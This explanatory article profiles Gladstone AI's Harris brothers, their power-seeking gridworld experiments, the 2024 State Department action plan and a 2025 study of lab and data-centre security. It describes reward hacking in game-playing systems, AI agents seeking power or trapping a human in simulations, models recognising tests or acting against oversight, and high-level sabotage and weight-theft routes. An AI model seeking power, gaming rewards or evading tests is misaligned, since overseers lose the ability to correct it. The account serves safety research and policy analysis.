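# Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI on national security and AGI risk

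## Who the Harris brothers are and why they fear losing control of AI

Edouard and Jeremie Harris are brothers who run Gladstone AI, a small company that advises the US government on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. They are known for two reports. The first, an action plan that the State Department commissioned, came out in March 2024. The second, *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), sets out what it would take to secure a national effort to build superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. The 2024 plan defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the nearer milestone, as AI that outperforms humans across all economically and strategically relevant domains. Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies building the most capable general-purpose systems.

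The brothers have two main fears about such systems. The first is weaponization, the deliberate use of AI to cause large-scale harm, for example through cyberattacks, biological weapons or disinformation. The second is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop or correct it. Alignment work aims to prevent loss of control by making systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

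Real cases may not divide neatly into loss of control and deliberate harm. *Misalignment and misuse*, by the researcher Katja Grace (2020), describes an outcome she thought likely, in which AI gives a group of people things they want at the expense of distant or future resources they do not care about. In that outcome, people have not lost control of the AI, but nobody set out to do harm either.

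### From physics to Washington

Jeremie trained as a physicist. According to *Jeremie Harris*, a profile in Coursalytics' course directory, he has degrees from Ottawa and Toronto and left a doctorate in the foundations of quantum mechanics to found a startup, SharpestMinds. Penguin Random House's *Jeremie Harris* describes it as a mentorship marketplace where students learn for free until they find work in AI. Policy Options lists the startup incubator Y Combinator among its backers. The company was founded in 2016 and has since been sold.

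The turning point came in 2020, when OpenAI released the language model GPT-3. In GZERO Media's interview *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie recalls that the principle behind the model looked extensible enough to expect "a radical acceleration in AI capabilities". Edouard later based his fictional *AI takeoff story* on that principle. It is set in a universe where the scaling hypothesis is completely right, so simple networks get smarter as they grow, given enough data and compute (the computing power that trains or runs a model), and clever design mostly slows things down.

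Jeremie brought the subject to a wider public by hosting the podcast of *Towards Data Science*, an online publication, and then *Last Week in AI*, which Vancouver Writers Fest's *Jeremie Harris* lists among his current work. Meanwhile, the brothers had founded Gladstone, with Jeremie as chief executive and Edouard as chief technology officer. GZERO Media implies that they founded it in 2021, while Craft's company database entry, *Gladstone AI*, gives 2022. Jeremie's account fits 2021 better, since he says they met their State Department sponsors a year before ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

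Gladstone sells training, consulting and software, mostly to government. The vendor profile *Gladstone AI* lists a product that helps officials search and summarize procurement contracts. The company benefits when officials worry about AI, so its warnings need checking. But Edouard was already publishing on alignment in 2020, before Gladstone existed.

### Capability without alignment

His 2020 post on LessWrong, a forum where much early alignment research appeared, starts with how neural networks learn. A network contains many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function measures how badly the network does at a task, such as predicting the next word of a text. The training procedure, gradient descent, calculates how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little, which is the slope for that weight. It then nudges every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. Steeper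 slopes produce bigger nudges, and the nudges stop when every slope reaches zero.

Edouard treated the procedure itself as having a goal. Its designers want the lowest possible loss, but he argued that the procedure really works toward zero slope. That also occurs at places they do not want, such as the bottom of a shallow dip when there is a much deeper valley elsewhere.

Two training runs might differ only in their starting weights, with run A ending in the deepest valley and run B in a shallow dip. Both reach zero slope, so on Edouard's account they are equally capable, but A is better aligned with what the designers wanted. A third run, C, differs from A in its learning rate, the number multiplied by the slope to set the size of each nudge. Run A shrinks the learning rate toward zero as training goes on, while run C keeps it constant and so circles the deepest point forever without landing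 on it. Run C's problem is capability, because it never settles at zero slope, which the procedure is designed to reach.

He then gave each property a number. Capability is the average improvement an optimizer makes on its objective over a very long run. Alignment is the ratio between the progress on the designers' objective and the progress on the procedure's own. Hence:

capability of the designer = alignment × capability of the procedure

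The same holds for anyone who delegates a job. The result depends on how good the subordinate is at pursuing their own aims, multiplied by how far those aims advance the job. Edouard himself pointed out an odd consequence of the definitions, which is that a bigger network makes gradient descent better aligned but no more capable, since gradient descent may reach zero slope just as well on a small network.

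After readers objected, Edouard wrote that the form he had given for the procedure's objective was wrong. It was wrong because going downhill can increase the slope. A ball just beside a hilltop rolls onto steeper ground, while a process that minimized slope would climb back to the top. He also conceded that rescaling the objective would change the alignment ratio, which means the number has no fixed meaning. The distinction still holds, because a system can get better at something without its designers getting what they wanted, and a capable system with a slightly wrong goal may be worse than an incapable one.

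### Putting a number on power

Why expect a wrong goal to be dangerous, though, and not merely useless? The usual answer is instrumental convergence, the idea that very different final goals call for similar intermediate ones, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. In 2022 Edouard set out to test this by experiment. He started from a measure that Alex Turner and colleagues had proposed:

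POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V∗(s) − R(s)]

Here s is a state, a complete description of the agent's situation, and R(s) is the reward the agent gets for being there. V∗(s) is the total reward it can collect from s onward if it acts as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, so an agent with a low γ is short-sighted. E is an average over many randomly drawn reward functions, which stand for the goals the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) keeps the agent from getting credit for happening to start in a rewarding state, and the factor in front turns a sum over an endless future into something like a reward per step.

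Suppose an agent must choose one of n end states and stay there forever, and the states' rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent picks the state with the largest reward, M, and receives γM + γ²M + γ³M and so on, which adds up to γM/(1 − γ). POWER multiplies this by (1 − γ)/γ, which leaves M, and then takes the average. On average, the largest of n random points between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1), because the points divide the interval into n + 1 gaps of equal average length and n of those gaps lie below the largest point. POWER is therefore 1/2 with one option, 3/4 with three and 9/10 with nine. Each additional option increases POWER by less than the one before.

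POWER gives sensible results on gridworlds, which are small boards where an agent moves from cell to cell. In a maze, it is high at junctions and low at dead ends. For far-sighted agents, it is concentrated in a few cells near the center, which hints that several such agents might end up seeking the same cells.

Edouard's contribution was to add a second agent. In his setup, a "human" first learns the best behavior for each of its possible goals while the "AI" moves at random. The human then stops learning, and the AI learns the best response to the human's behavior. This represents a machine that learns so fast that people seem not to change at all. The human's POWER is the reward its fixed behavior still gets in a world the AI has optimized for itself.

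On a three-by-three board, two agents with identical rewards had identical POWER everywhere. The human had slightly more POWER with the AI in the center and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the places swapped (0.914), because the AI could serve their shared goal better. When their rewards were unrelated, the correlation between the agents' POWERs fell to about −0.5. States that were good for one tended to be bad for the other, although neither had any stake in the other's goal. Edouard called this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The correlation between POWERs returned to zero only when the correlation between rewards was about 0.2, though that figure depends on how he blended shared and independent rewards.

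Harris and simonsdsuo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence* (the second name is a forum handle), moved the experiment to a maze of 31 cells, kept the goals unrelated, and tried it with and without a rule against sharing a cell. The correlations between the two agents' POWERs were:

| Planning horizon | Agents may share a cell | Agents may not share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short (γ = 0.1) | −0.54 | −0.45 |
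| Long (γ = 0.99) | −0.32 | −0.45 |

The rule eased the conflict between short-sighted agents, because standing next to each other left both with fewer options, but it made the conflict between far-sighted agents worse. The AI's POWER was highest where it could trap the human in a dead-end corridor. The experimenters were surprised by how abruptly this option appeared, somewhere above γ = 0.9.

### From the grid to a trained model

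Some of the conflict may not carry over to a real AI system, because it comes from the way the experiment assigns rewards. Each agent gets a separate random reward for every pair of positions the two can occupy, so whenever the AI moves, the human's reward for each cell changes. If each agent's reward had depended only on its own cell, then in the version where they can share cells, neither could have affected the other, and the correlation would have been zero. The corridor result seems more likely to carry over, because being trapped is bad for nearly any goal.

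The AI's dominance is also an assumption, since the human can never adapt. In the comments under the posts, Edouard agreed that this makes the setup a model of the extreme case and a poor guide to any period in which people and machines still learn at comparable speeds. Training on human text and human feedback shapes a language model's goals, well or badly, so an average over goals drawn uniformly at random reveals little about the particular goals it has. The measure also scores situations rather than describing behavior. When a reader asked about a machine that only wants paperclips, Edouard replied that it would first build up POWER and then spend it, perhaps ending with none.

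Edouard Harris and simonsdsuo called their results existence proofs that rest on anecdotal examples, and said their hundreds of runs had covered a tiny part of the possible settings. Harris later released the code as POWERplay so others could test more settings.

Philosophers have criticized the underlying idea. David Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, disputes the step from "power is useful for many goals" to the conclusions that AI systems will seek it and that alignment will be hard. The draft *Instrumental Convergence?* considers a superintelligent agent whose goals are unknown, and notes that the philosopher Nick Bostrom urges humility about such an agent's ends but shows none about its means. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the thesis but doubts that it predicts much about an agent whose goals are unknown, though it predicts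 more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power.

That exception matters here because a superintelligence is the kind of agent it describes. The argument from convergence is weak for today's systems, so the brothers need other evidence about them. It does give some reason to worry about the systems they fear most, but it doesn't show how likely the bad outcome is.

### What lab researchers told them

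By 2025 the brothers were relying less on theory and more on interviews. Lab insiders described to them a plan for reaching superintelligence that requires no new conceptual breakthrough in capabilities. The labs would scale up their systems until AI agents can do AI research, use those agents to build better ones, and repeat.

The plan for control is much vaguer. Its most developed form needs three things. Tools for reading a network's internal workings must become good enough to detect deception. Developers must then find a way to remove the dangerous tendency, not just hide it. And each new generation of agents must stay controllable by methods that nobody has tried at that level, while being at least as good at control research as at capability research. The Harris brothers think the first two need major breakthroughs that the market will not pay for, because most current control work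 protects brands. They also cite cases in which models acted against human oversight during tests.

The Harris brothers' most quoted evidence is their report that alignment researchers, in private conversations, rarely put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence below 10%. Typical estimates ran from 10% to 80%, and many researchers had raised theirs over the previous year. According to a footnote, these figures come from discussions with 12 current or former frontier lab researchers.

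Twelve people is a very small sample, and it may also be skewed. The brothers do not explain how they chose the twelve, but elsewhere they describe their sources as a network of insiders built up over four years, so the twelve may well have already shared their worries. People who choose to work on alignment are more likely than their colleagues to think it is hard, and some of those who have left a lab may have left over safety. The question is also vague, because it sets no time limit and leaves unclear whether a brief, recoverable failure would count. The range of answers, from one in ten to four in five, is closer to a record of disagreement than to an estimate.

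Harris and Harris add that researchers with and without a financial interest in the labs gave similar answers. They take this as evidence against the suspicion that people talk of catastrophe to win regulation that shuts out competitors. But with twelve people split into two groups, only a very large difference would have been visible. The interviews do show that some people close to the work privately take the danger seriously, whether or not they stand to gain from saying so, but they don't establish how likely catastrophe is. The brothers are less gloomy than the range of answers suggests, and write that they are optimistic that control "can be solved well enough" for a national project.

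### How soon

How pressing this fear is depends partly on how soon superintelligence could arrive. Harris and Harris relay the argument of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that it may well arrive before the end of the decade. In April 2025, they wrote that many in Silicon Valley thought AI able to automate most software engineering was less than a year away. Interviews with current and former lab employees persuaded them that this belief was sincere and well-founded. Such interviews are good evidence that the belief is sincere but weaker evidence that the forecast is right, particularly when the forecasters work for the companies that would profit.

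Insiders at a lab the report doesn't name said that as of February 2025 AI had written as much as 50% of the lab's codebase, and that they expected 75% by the end of the year. The 50% figure is an upper limit, and because a codebase builds up over years, the insiders may have meant the share of new code.

Events since then support the insiders' forecasts. As of December 2026, AI writes most of the code at the leading labs, and AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. We can't tell from this whether one unnamed lab reached 75% by the end of 2025, but the forecast had the right direction and its size was at least plausible. The one-year forecast for software engineering is harder to judge, because engineers also decide what to build and answer for it when it breaks, and a few AI companies don't account for most of the software work in the economy.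 Even so, a reader who dismissed these forecasts as sales talk in April 2025 would have been further off than one who believed them and allowed for some delay.

A good record of predicting AI's progress in coding makes the same people's views on how fast AI research will speed up somewhat more credible, since speeding up that research is the next step in the labs' plan. It adds much less credibility to their estimates of the risk of losing control, which nobody can check before a superintelligence exists.

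## The 2024 action plan for the State Department

In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) proposed a plan for the US government to address these fears. Mark Beall, a former Defense Department official, founded Gladstone with the brothers. The three wrote the plan for the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which works on chemical, biological and nuclear threats.

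The brothers had trouble finding a customer. According to TIME's *U.S. Must Move 'Decisively' to Avert 'Extinction-Level' Threat From AI*, many officials at their early briefings agreed that AI was dangerous but said dealing with it was another team's job. In late 2021 they found the bureau, which accepted responsibility for it. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report that could help it decide whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. Gladstone won the $250,000 contract.

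Gladstone spent thirteen months on the plan and consulted more than 200 people in governments, cloud companies, safety organizations and frontier labs. It delivered the plan in February 2024 and published it on March 11. The State Department paid for the plan but did not endorse it, and according to a disclaimer on the first page, the authors alone are responsible for its views. The department did not respond when TIME asked what it had decided about monitoring AI.

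### The risk survey behind the plan

Much of the risk analysis comes from a November 2023 companion volume, *Survey of AI Technologies and AI R&D Trajectories*. Harris, Harris and Beall (2023) list forms of weaponization from mass cyberattacks and tailored disinformation to drone swarms and engineered pathogens. They argue that nobody can cleanly separate safe models from dangerous ones, because a model that learns to write ordinary code has also learned much of what it needs to write malware.

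They illustrate loss of control with failures in simple games. OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Instead of racing, the boat circled in a small enclosed area, smashing into walls and other objects to collect points, and got a very high score. The designers had rewarded the wrong thing. In another game, CoinRun, the designers correctly rewarded the system for reaching a coin, but during training the coin was always in the same place. When researchers moved the coin, the system ignored it and went to the old spot, because the goal it had learned matched the intended one only while the coin stayed in its usual place.

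Neither failure hurt anyone, but Harris and colleagues argued that such failures could become catastrophic because capable systems tend to seek power whatever their goals, an idea Edouard had tested on gridworlds. They put weaponization and alignment failure ahead of other risks partly because both already occurred in mild forms and because better control over AI would also reduce accidents. They also thought alignment gave rivals a reason to cooperate, since an uncontrollable system endangers whoever builds it. The brothers later became much more doubtful about agreements with China.

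In the survey, Harris and colleagues thought it very likely that within three years, by late 2026, AI would have at least some of a set of dangerous abilities, including catastrophic malware attacks, help with designing bioweapons and directing swarms of autonomous agents. The forecast about cyberattacks has proved fairly accurate. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, traces a 2026 change in federal policy to Anthropic's announcement that April that its model Mythos had formidable hacking capabilities.

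### Why the labs might not restrain themselves

The case for government intervention rests on the labs' incentives. If the first company to build AGI stands to collect most of the profit, every lab has a strong reason to scale up as fast as it can. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, but guarding the weights takes time and money, so a lab that spends heavily on security may fall behind. If someone steals the model and uses it to attack a power grid, most of the damage falls on people with no stake in the lab. Managers who sincerely care about safety can therefore still spend less on it than the public would want.

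Reinforcement learning from human feedback, one of the survey's examples, complicates this argument. In this method, people rate a model's answers and training favors the answers they prefer. It began as alignment research and became a key part of ChatGPT's success, so the market does pay for safety work that improves the product. The argument is stronger for work customers never notice, such as keeping out foreign spies or studying systems that do not exist yet.

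The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2024) accepted this reasoning in his review, *On the Gladstone Report*, but thought the interviews offered in support would not persuade a skeptic. The plan quotes three worried insiders on the labs' lack of preparation. A skeptic could assume these were the three most worried people out of 200, and Mowshowitz wanted to know what share of those interviewed thought their own lab was unprepared.

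Gladstone also asked insiders how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe with "global and irreversible" effects during 2024, and got answers from 4% to 20%. No such catastrophe happened, but this is weak evidence against the forecasts, which implied an 80% to 96% chance of a year without one. The question's wording is a bigger problem because, as Mowshowitz pointed out, even an election can have global and irreversible effects.

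### Five lines of effort

Harris and colleagues grouped their proposals into five "lines of effort". Defense in depth means using several overlapping safeguards so that no single failure is fatal.

The first line covers the next one to three years and relies on the executive branch, because Congress might move too slowly. An AI Observatory would track the most advanced systems and keep the government informed. An interagency task force would oversee interim safety rules for the labs, and the government would tighten its control over the supply chain, including exports of AI chips. The plan is weakest on legal authority. According to Mowshowitz, the full version lists four laws that might permit such rules, including the Defense Production Act, but notes that they might not apply. In that case the government would ask the labs to comply voluntarily, which fits badly with the argument that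 they won't restrain themselves.

The second line of effort would prepare the government for emergencies. It includes working groups, a framework of warning signs, contingency plans, and courses on AI for officials. Gladstone sells such courses, so it stood to gain from this recommendation.

Under the third line, the government would develop industry standards and pay for safety research, including alignment methods that would still work on AGI. Some research would use public models, some would need secure access to the labs' own models, and some would be secret. The plan warns that a test can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot prove that a model lacks one, and that a capable model might recognize a test and behave differently. These limits matter for the rest of the plan because a regulator would need such tests to decide which models are safe.

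The fourth line is the most radical and would require an act of Congress. It would create a Frontier AI Systems Administration (FAISA) to write rules and license AI development. The full plan gives an example of licensing with four tiers based on compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Tier 2 starts at 10²³ FLOP, Tier 3 at 10²⁴ and Tier 4 at 10²⁵. A Tier 2 model moves up to Tier 3 if it scores 70% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. The plan treats a leak of a Tier 3 model's weights as irreversible and possibly dangerous to national security. Developers could not train Tier 4 models until the agency had enough evidence of safety to raise the limit.

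Developers would also owe a duty of care, so victims could sue them for failing to prevent accidental harm, break-ins to other people's systems or theft of their models' weights. A developer could volunteer for Tier 3 regulation to gain protection from strict liability, which would make it pay for harm even if it had been careful. The most brazen violations would be crimes. TIME reports that Harris and colleagues wanted the authorities to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with jail as a penalty. In an emergency, FAISA could suspend licenses or halt AI development generally, and companies could sue for their losses if the order later proved unjustified.

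The fifth line would extend these rules abroad through a treaty, an International AI Agency to check compliance, and a group of allies to control the supply chain. Cloud providers would report large training runs, and features built into chips would help track how the chips are used. Mowshowitz asked why China would join a system in which the United States and its allies control the chips, and found no answer in the plan. Harris and colleagues list reliable verification as an unsolved problem.

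### Eighteen months to GPT-4

Harris and colleagues decide how strict the limits should be using the breakout timeline, the time an actor would need to train a model from scratch that matches the current state of the art. Arms control experts use a similar idea for nuclear weapons. If contingency planners say how much warning they need, regulators can work out how much computing power to allow an unlicensed actor. In the plan's example, the actor would need 18 months, under worst-case assumptions, to train a model equivalent to GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time.

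A simplified version of the calculation is:

time = training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed per chip × utilization)

Mowshowitz cites an estimate from the forecasting site Metaculus, based on work by the research group Epoch AI, that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP). Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, is rated at 989 trillion operations per second. If it achieves 40% of that in practice, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, one chip performs roughly 1.9 × 10²² operations in eighteen months (about 47 million seconds). Training GPT-4 in that time would therefore take about 1,100 chips.

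That is a small number next to the 350,000 H100s that a commenter under the review credited to Meta alone. At the same utilization, those could do the job in under two days if they could all work on one model. The 18-month target can therefore apply only to developers outside the big labs, which would need licenses instead. It works only if the government can tell who is buying chips by the thousand.

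Suppose that better methods make training ten times as efficient. The same 1,100 chips would finish in 1.8 months, and regulators would have to cut the allowance to about 110 chips to restore the original 18 months. A fixed limit on training compute would also grow weaker as methods improve. GPT-4 is above a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, but after a tenfold gain an equivalent model would need only 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and would be legal at any lab with a Tier 3 license. After a few more gains of that size, it would fall below Tier 2, where developers don't have to test their models on MMLU.

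A fixed limit also catches more models over time, because the leading labs keep using more compute. Kumar and Manning (2025) estimate in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level may pose systemic risk.

The definition of the breakout timeline is also complicated because it is measured against the state of the art, which keeps advancing. According to the survey, the compute behind leading models was growing about fourfold a year. If the best model needed four times as much compute as GPT-4 and methods had not improved, 1,100 chips would take six years to match it. The official timeline could therefore lengthen while the time needed to reach GPT-4's level shrank. The time to reach a fixed level matters more if the danger is a particular ability,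 such as helping to design a pathogen, but the time to reach the current state of the art is the right measure if the danger is that a rival catches up with the leaders.

Harris and colleagues recognized the efficiency problem and wanted regulators to update the thresholds. They also suggested that FAISA might block the publication of research that makes training more efficient, though they conceded that this could hurt the US industry and might be impossible. Blocking publication would be hard to justify for ordinary improvements. According to Mowshowitz, the plan's examples include FlashAttention, a faster way to run a standard part of a language model.

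### The reception

Greg Allen, who directs an AI center at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to ban training above a compute threshold. Policy at the time required transparency above such thresholds, and he expected no change "absent some kind of exogenous shock". Mowshowitz replied that even a reporting threshold would have looked unlikely a year or two earlier, before a shock came, and that more shocks would follow.

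Mowshowitz himself objected to the numbers. He thought the plan put GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra in the forbidden tier already, so it would have sent the industry backward. He thought 10²⁷ FLOP was the lowest realistic level for a ban and 10²⁸ more likely. TIME had described a limit just above GPT-4's compute, but a limit of 10²⁵ would be below it if GPT-4 really took twice that. Edouard Harris answered that the thresholds were all examples, not recommendations, because any number would soon be out of date. Mowshowitz accepted the correction but said that people would treat the examples as proposals anyway, and that an example should be the number its author would choose today.

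Even with Edouard's answer, Congress would not know without the numbers whether it was creating an agency that could outlaw almost no training runs or all the leading ones.

The proposals on open weights, which anyone can download and run, also drew opposition. Ben Brooks, a former head of public policy at the open-model company Stability AI, was among the critics of the plan's thresholds. Brooks (2025) later warned in *Frontier AI Should Be Open-Source* that keeping the best models behind paywalls because of speculative risks could create "a new form of digital feudalism". Edouard acknowledged the benefits of open models, including for safety research, but argued in VentureBeat's *Action plan long in the making provides policy guidelines* that the risks outweigh them as models grow more powerful, because nobody can recall a model after its release. The survey supports this with evidence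 that users can remove a model's safety training cheaply, and have even done so by accident for less than a dollar. But it doesn't show that the models available in 2024 were dangerous enough to justify a ban. Mowshowitz, who worries about AI more than most people, thought a leak of GPT-3.5, a Tier 3 model, would not be a big deal.

Allen asked whether a US ban would drive open-source developers to Europe. The plan's remedy is the treaty in its fifth line of effort, so the US ban depends on the part of the plan that is hardest to achieve.

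Free-market critics commonly argue that regulating AI would make the United States lose to China. The action plan accepts that safety rules slow companies down, but argues that its own rules would affect few developers and that better security would stop rivals from stealing American models. Mowshowitz found this persuasive in principle, though he thought the example thresholds would gravely harm American competitiveness. He also noticed that the plan did not address what he considered the best arguments against regulation: that governments regulate badly and that large companies learn to turn the rules to their advantage.

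People worried about AI safety were more welcoming. A LessWrong post, *AI Safety Action Plan*, praised the proposals as detailed and concrete on the day they came out, though its author had read the summary and only skimmed the rest. Mowshowitz also liked the plan's structure, and would have preferred the whole plan to doing nothing if other countries had cooperated.

### Testimony and briefings

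Jeremie also made his case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, testifying about the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. The bill that contained the act died in January 2025, when the governor general prorogued Parliament.

In Washington, the brothers have worked mainly through private briefings. They told VentureBeat in March 2024 that they would concentrate on briefing policymakers, with a focus on action by Congress and the executive branch. Beall left Gladstone to start Americans for AI Safety, a political fundraising group that launched on the day the plan came out. His later advocacy, including public testimony in June 2025 to the House select committee on competition with China, was therefore not on Gladstone's behalf.

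### What the government did instead

Federal policy on open weights went against Gladstone's recommendations. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications, recommended collecting evidence before deciding on any restrictions. But it agreed with Gladstone that the government lacked the capacity to monitor and respond to many of the risks. The Trump administration's *2025 AI Action Plan* let developers decide whether to release open models and called for a supportive environment for them.

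The executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 expressly rules out using it to create mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*. It invites developers to give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. But Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* reports that within weeks, officials had used the voluntary system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The administration also applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, which forced the company to withdraw them from public access. The Center for American Progress calls the result "de facto licensing".

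This resembles the emergency powers in the 2024 plan, but under the order, security agencies judge models by a classified test of their hacking abilities, which avoids the problem with fixed compute limits. The order also lacks the safeguards that Harris and colleagues wanted Congress to write into law, such as a company's right to sue over an unjustified order.

Some proposed legislation comes closer to the plan. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* analyzes the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue developers over defective designs and failures to warn but doesn't focus on catastrophe as the plan does. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* mentions a bipartisan bill that raised the possibility of the government shutting down dangerous systems.

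Closer oversight also has support inside the industry. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in 2026 for "pacing the frontier", which would include placing independent evaluators inside frontier labs and coordinating safety standards across developers and governments. The 2024 plan also proposed common safety standards, but it would have had a licensing agency enforce them.

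These similarities don't show that the plan influenced anyone. Many people had already converged on similar proposals by March 2024, as Mowshowitz noted, and the 2026 executive order followed alarm over one model's hacking abilities.

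## The 2025 findings on spying and sabotage at AI labs and data centers

After the 2024 plan, the brothers spent twelve months studying how well labs and data centers could withstand foreign spies and saboteurs. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including lab researchers and executives, former intelligence officers, former government hackers, and data center builders. In November 2024 they toured a data center with former special forces operators, who looked at it as attackers would.

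The Harris brothers blacked out the most sensitive passages in the public version of their report. Perrigo writes in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* that, according to the brothers, the full version had circulated in the Trump White House. The redactions are sensible, because many of the missing passages seem to describe ways to disable or spy on data centers, but they keep outsiders from checking some of the main claims. Most of the sources are also anonymous.

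Some of the testimony dates from the interviews for the 2024 plan. Lab insiders told the brothers that foreign governments were regularly stealing the weights of leading models, and that executives at some labs had rejected their own researchers' requests for better security. One researcher repeated a running joke that their lab was "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on everything it did. Jeremie told The Washington Times (2024) that researchers took their laptops to the nearest Starbucks to work.

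### A cheap attack on an expensive building

One of the former operators estimated that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of a data center, provided the attacker had the necessary parts. Harris and Harris put the cost of such attacks at $20,000 to $30,000. The head of security at the site, which they valued at $2 billion, told them recovery would take at least six months and perhaps a year.

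The attack would destroy a component, not the whole facility, so the damage per dollar spent would be less than the $100,000 found by dividing $2 billion by $20,000. The owner would have to pay for repairs and would lose the use of the building and its chips in the meantime. If the facility loses its value evenly over five years as its chips become obsolete, six idle months would waste $200 million and a full year would waste $400 million. Even without repairs, that is roughly 7,000 to 20,000 times the cost of the attack. The lost months could matter more than the money in a race to build superintelligence.

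Harris and Harris say protection would cost a few hundred thousand dollars. At $300,000, it would be worth buying if it cut the chance of a $200 million loss by even 0.15 percentage points. They attribute the neglect to the lack of a consistent security standard, which leaves data centers to do whatever their contracts with customers require.

The brothers recommend that people who have carried out such operations for governments help design new sites. They also want the government to fund small prototypes that testers can try to break before anyone builds a full-size version. Since no site can be completely secure, they would settle for defenses that force attackers to reveal who they are, so that the United States could credibly threaten to retaliate.

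The cost estimate is based on the judgment of a few experts, and readers cannot see how those experts reached it. The brothers also told Perrigo about a real attack that would have shut down a similar data center for months if it had succeeded, but they did not name the company or the component.

Public evidence that data centers are military targets came in March 2026, when Iranian drones struck three Amazon facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to *Securing the Stack* (2026), a report by the think tank American Security Project. It was the first publicly confirmed military attack on data centers capable of running AI. The think tank considers physical attacks inside the United States more likely to come from Americans than from foreign states.

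### Parts, chips and leaking signals

Repairs could take even longer if China held back parts. According to Harris and Harris, the overwhelming majority of transformer substations contain Chinese-made components that an attacker could use for sabotage, and some data center parts have no supplier outside China. They expect deliveries to slow "mysteriously" as China keeps more parts for its own projects. Inspecting parts on arrival would help, but a former intelligence official told them the only guaranteed defense is controlling the whole supply chain, from the mine to the finished installation. They want the United States to make as many critical parts as possible at home, which they admit would take years.

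*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, for which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) consulted 21 experts, also recommends moving key supply chains out of China. The dependence on Chinese supply chains is therefore well established, but tampering is not. The closest case that Harris and Harris cite, back-door electronics in Chinese-made transformers, did not involve an AI data center.

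The baseboard management controller, a small chip that monitors a server's temperature, power and errors, is a less familiar weak point. It keeps running when the server is off and has privileged access to the hardware, so whoever controlled it could do crippling damage. One Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70% of the world's supply, so a single flaw could affect a large share of AI servers. The brothers want a simpler American alternative that is easy to audit, with government purchase guarantees to create demand.

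*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, also lists these controllers among the threats. The 70% figure shows how far a compromise could spread but doesn't measure how likely one is. The brothers infer from ASPEED's importance that China is probably targeting the company.

Taiwan is also a bottleneck for packaging, the step that connects chips to one another and to memory and power. Harris and Harris estimate that the Arizona factory of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips, could produce enough for 11.5 million H100s a year if it made nothing else. TSMC could package about 11 million a year, but it does almost all of its packaging in Taiwan. If China invaded, the United States could still make chips but would struggle to package them. Intel could package perhaps 3.5 million a year, much of that in North America.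 A new plant in Arizona would not be complete until 2028.

The brothers recommend purchase guarantees for American packaging companies. They concede that some of this might not matter if superintelligence arrived within about two years, because the United States probably already had enough chips.

Hardware can also reveal secrets while it runs, because it emits electromagnetic waves, sound and vibration, and its power use changes with the task. The brothers watched a demonstration in which power use alone revealed the architecture of a small AI model, though not its weights. They think some governments could plausibly extract weights directly from such signals under certain conditions, but they redacted their evidence.

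The usual objection to such leaks, that they are too slow, applies to model weights but not to encryption keys. At an illustrative 1,000 bits per second, collecting one terabyte of weights would take about 250 years, while a 256-bit key would take a quarter of a second. Key theft is therefore the more believable danger, and IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against it. The remedies include shielding and extra distance around equipment, which designers must plan before construction. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that current standards rarely call for enough of this protection outside classified sites.

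### Weights, ideas and the building around them

Spies may also be able to steal a lab's models through flaws in its software. A former OpenAI researcher told the brothers about two vulnerabilities. The first could give users access to the weights of the lab's most valuable model, and the second would have let any employee copy weights off the servers unnoticed. He said both had gone unaddressed for months after staff flagged them. OpenAI told Perrigo that the claims "appear outdated" and that a board committee oversees its security program. Neither side said whether anyone had exploited the flaws.

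Labs also depend on open-source software libraries, some of which have had security breaches. The Harrises want the military's process for approving software to cover these libraries. They also want the National Security Agency (NSA) to help test the labs' defenses.

Algorithmic insights are harder to guard than model weights. Researchers told the brothers that a single insight could make training ten times as efficient, and that one expert could explain it to another in ten minutes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, reports that better algorithms made training about three times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold insight equals a little over two years of progress. The study also found that insights can leak through casual conversations, conference talks and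 visible screens, so a lab cannot protect them just by securing its servers.

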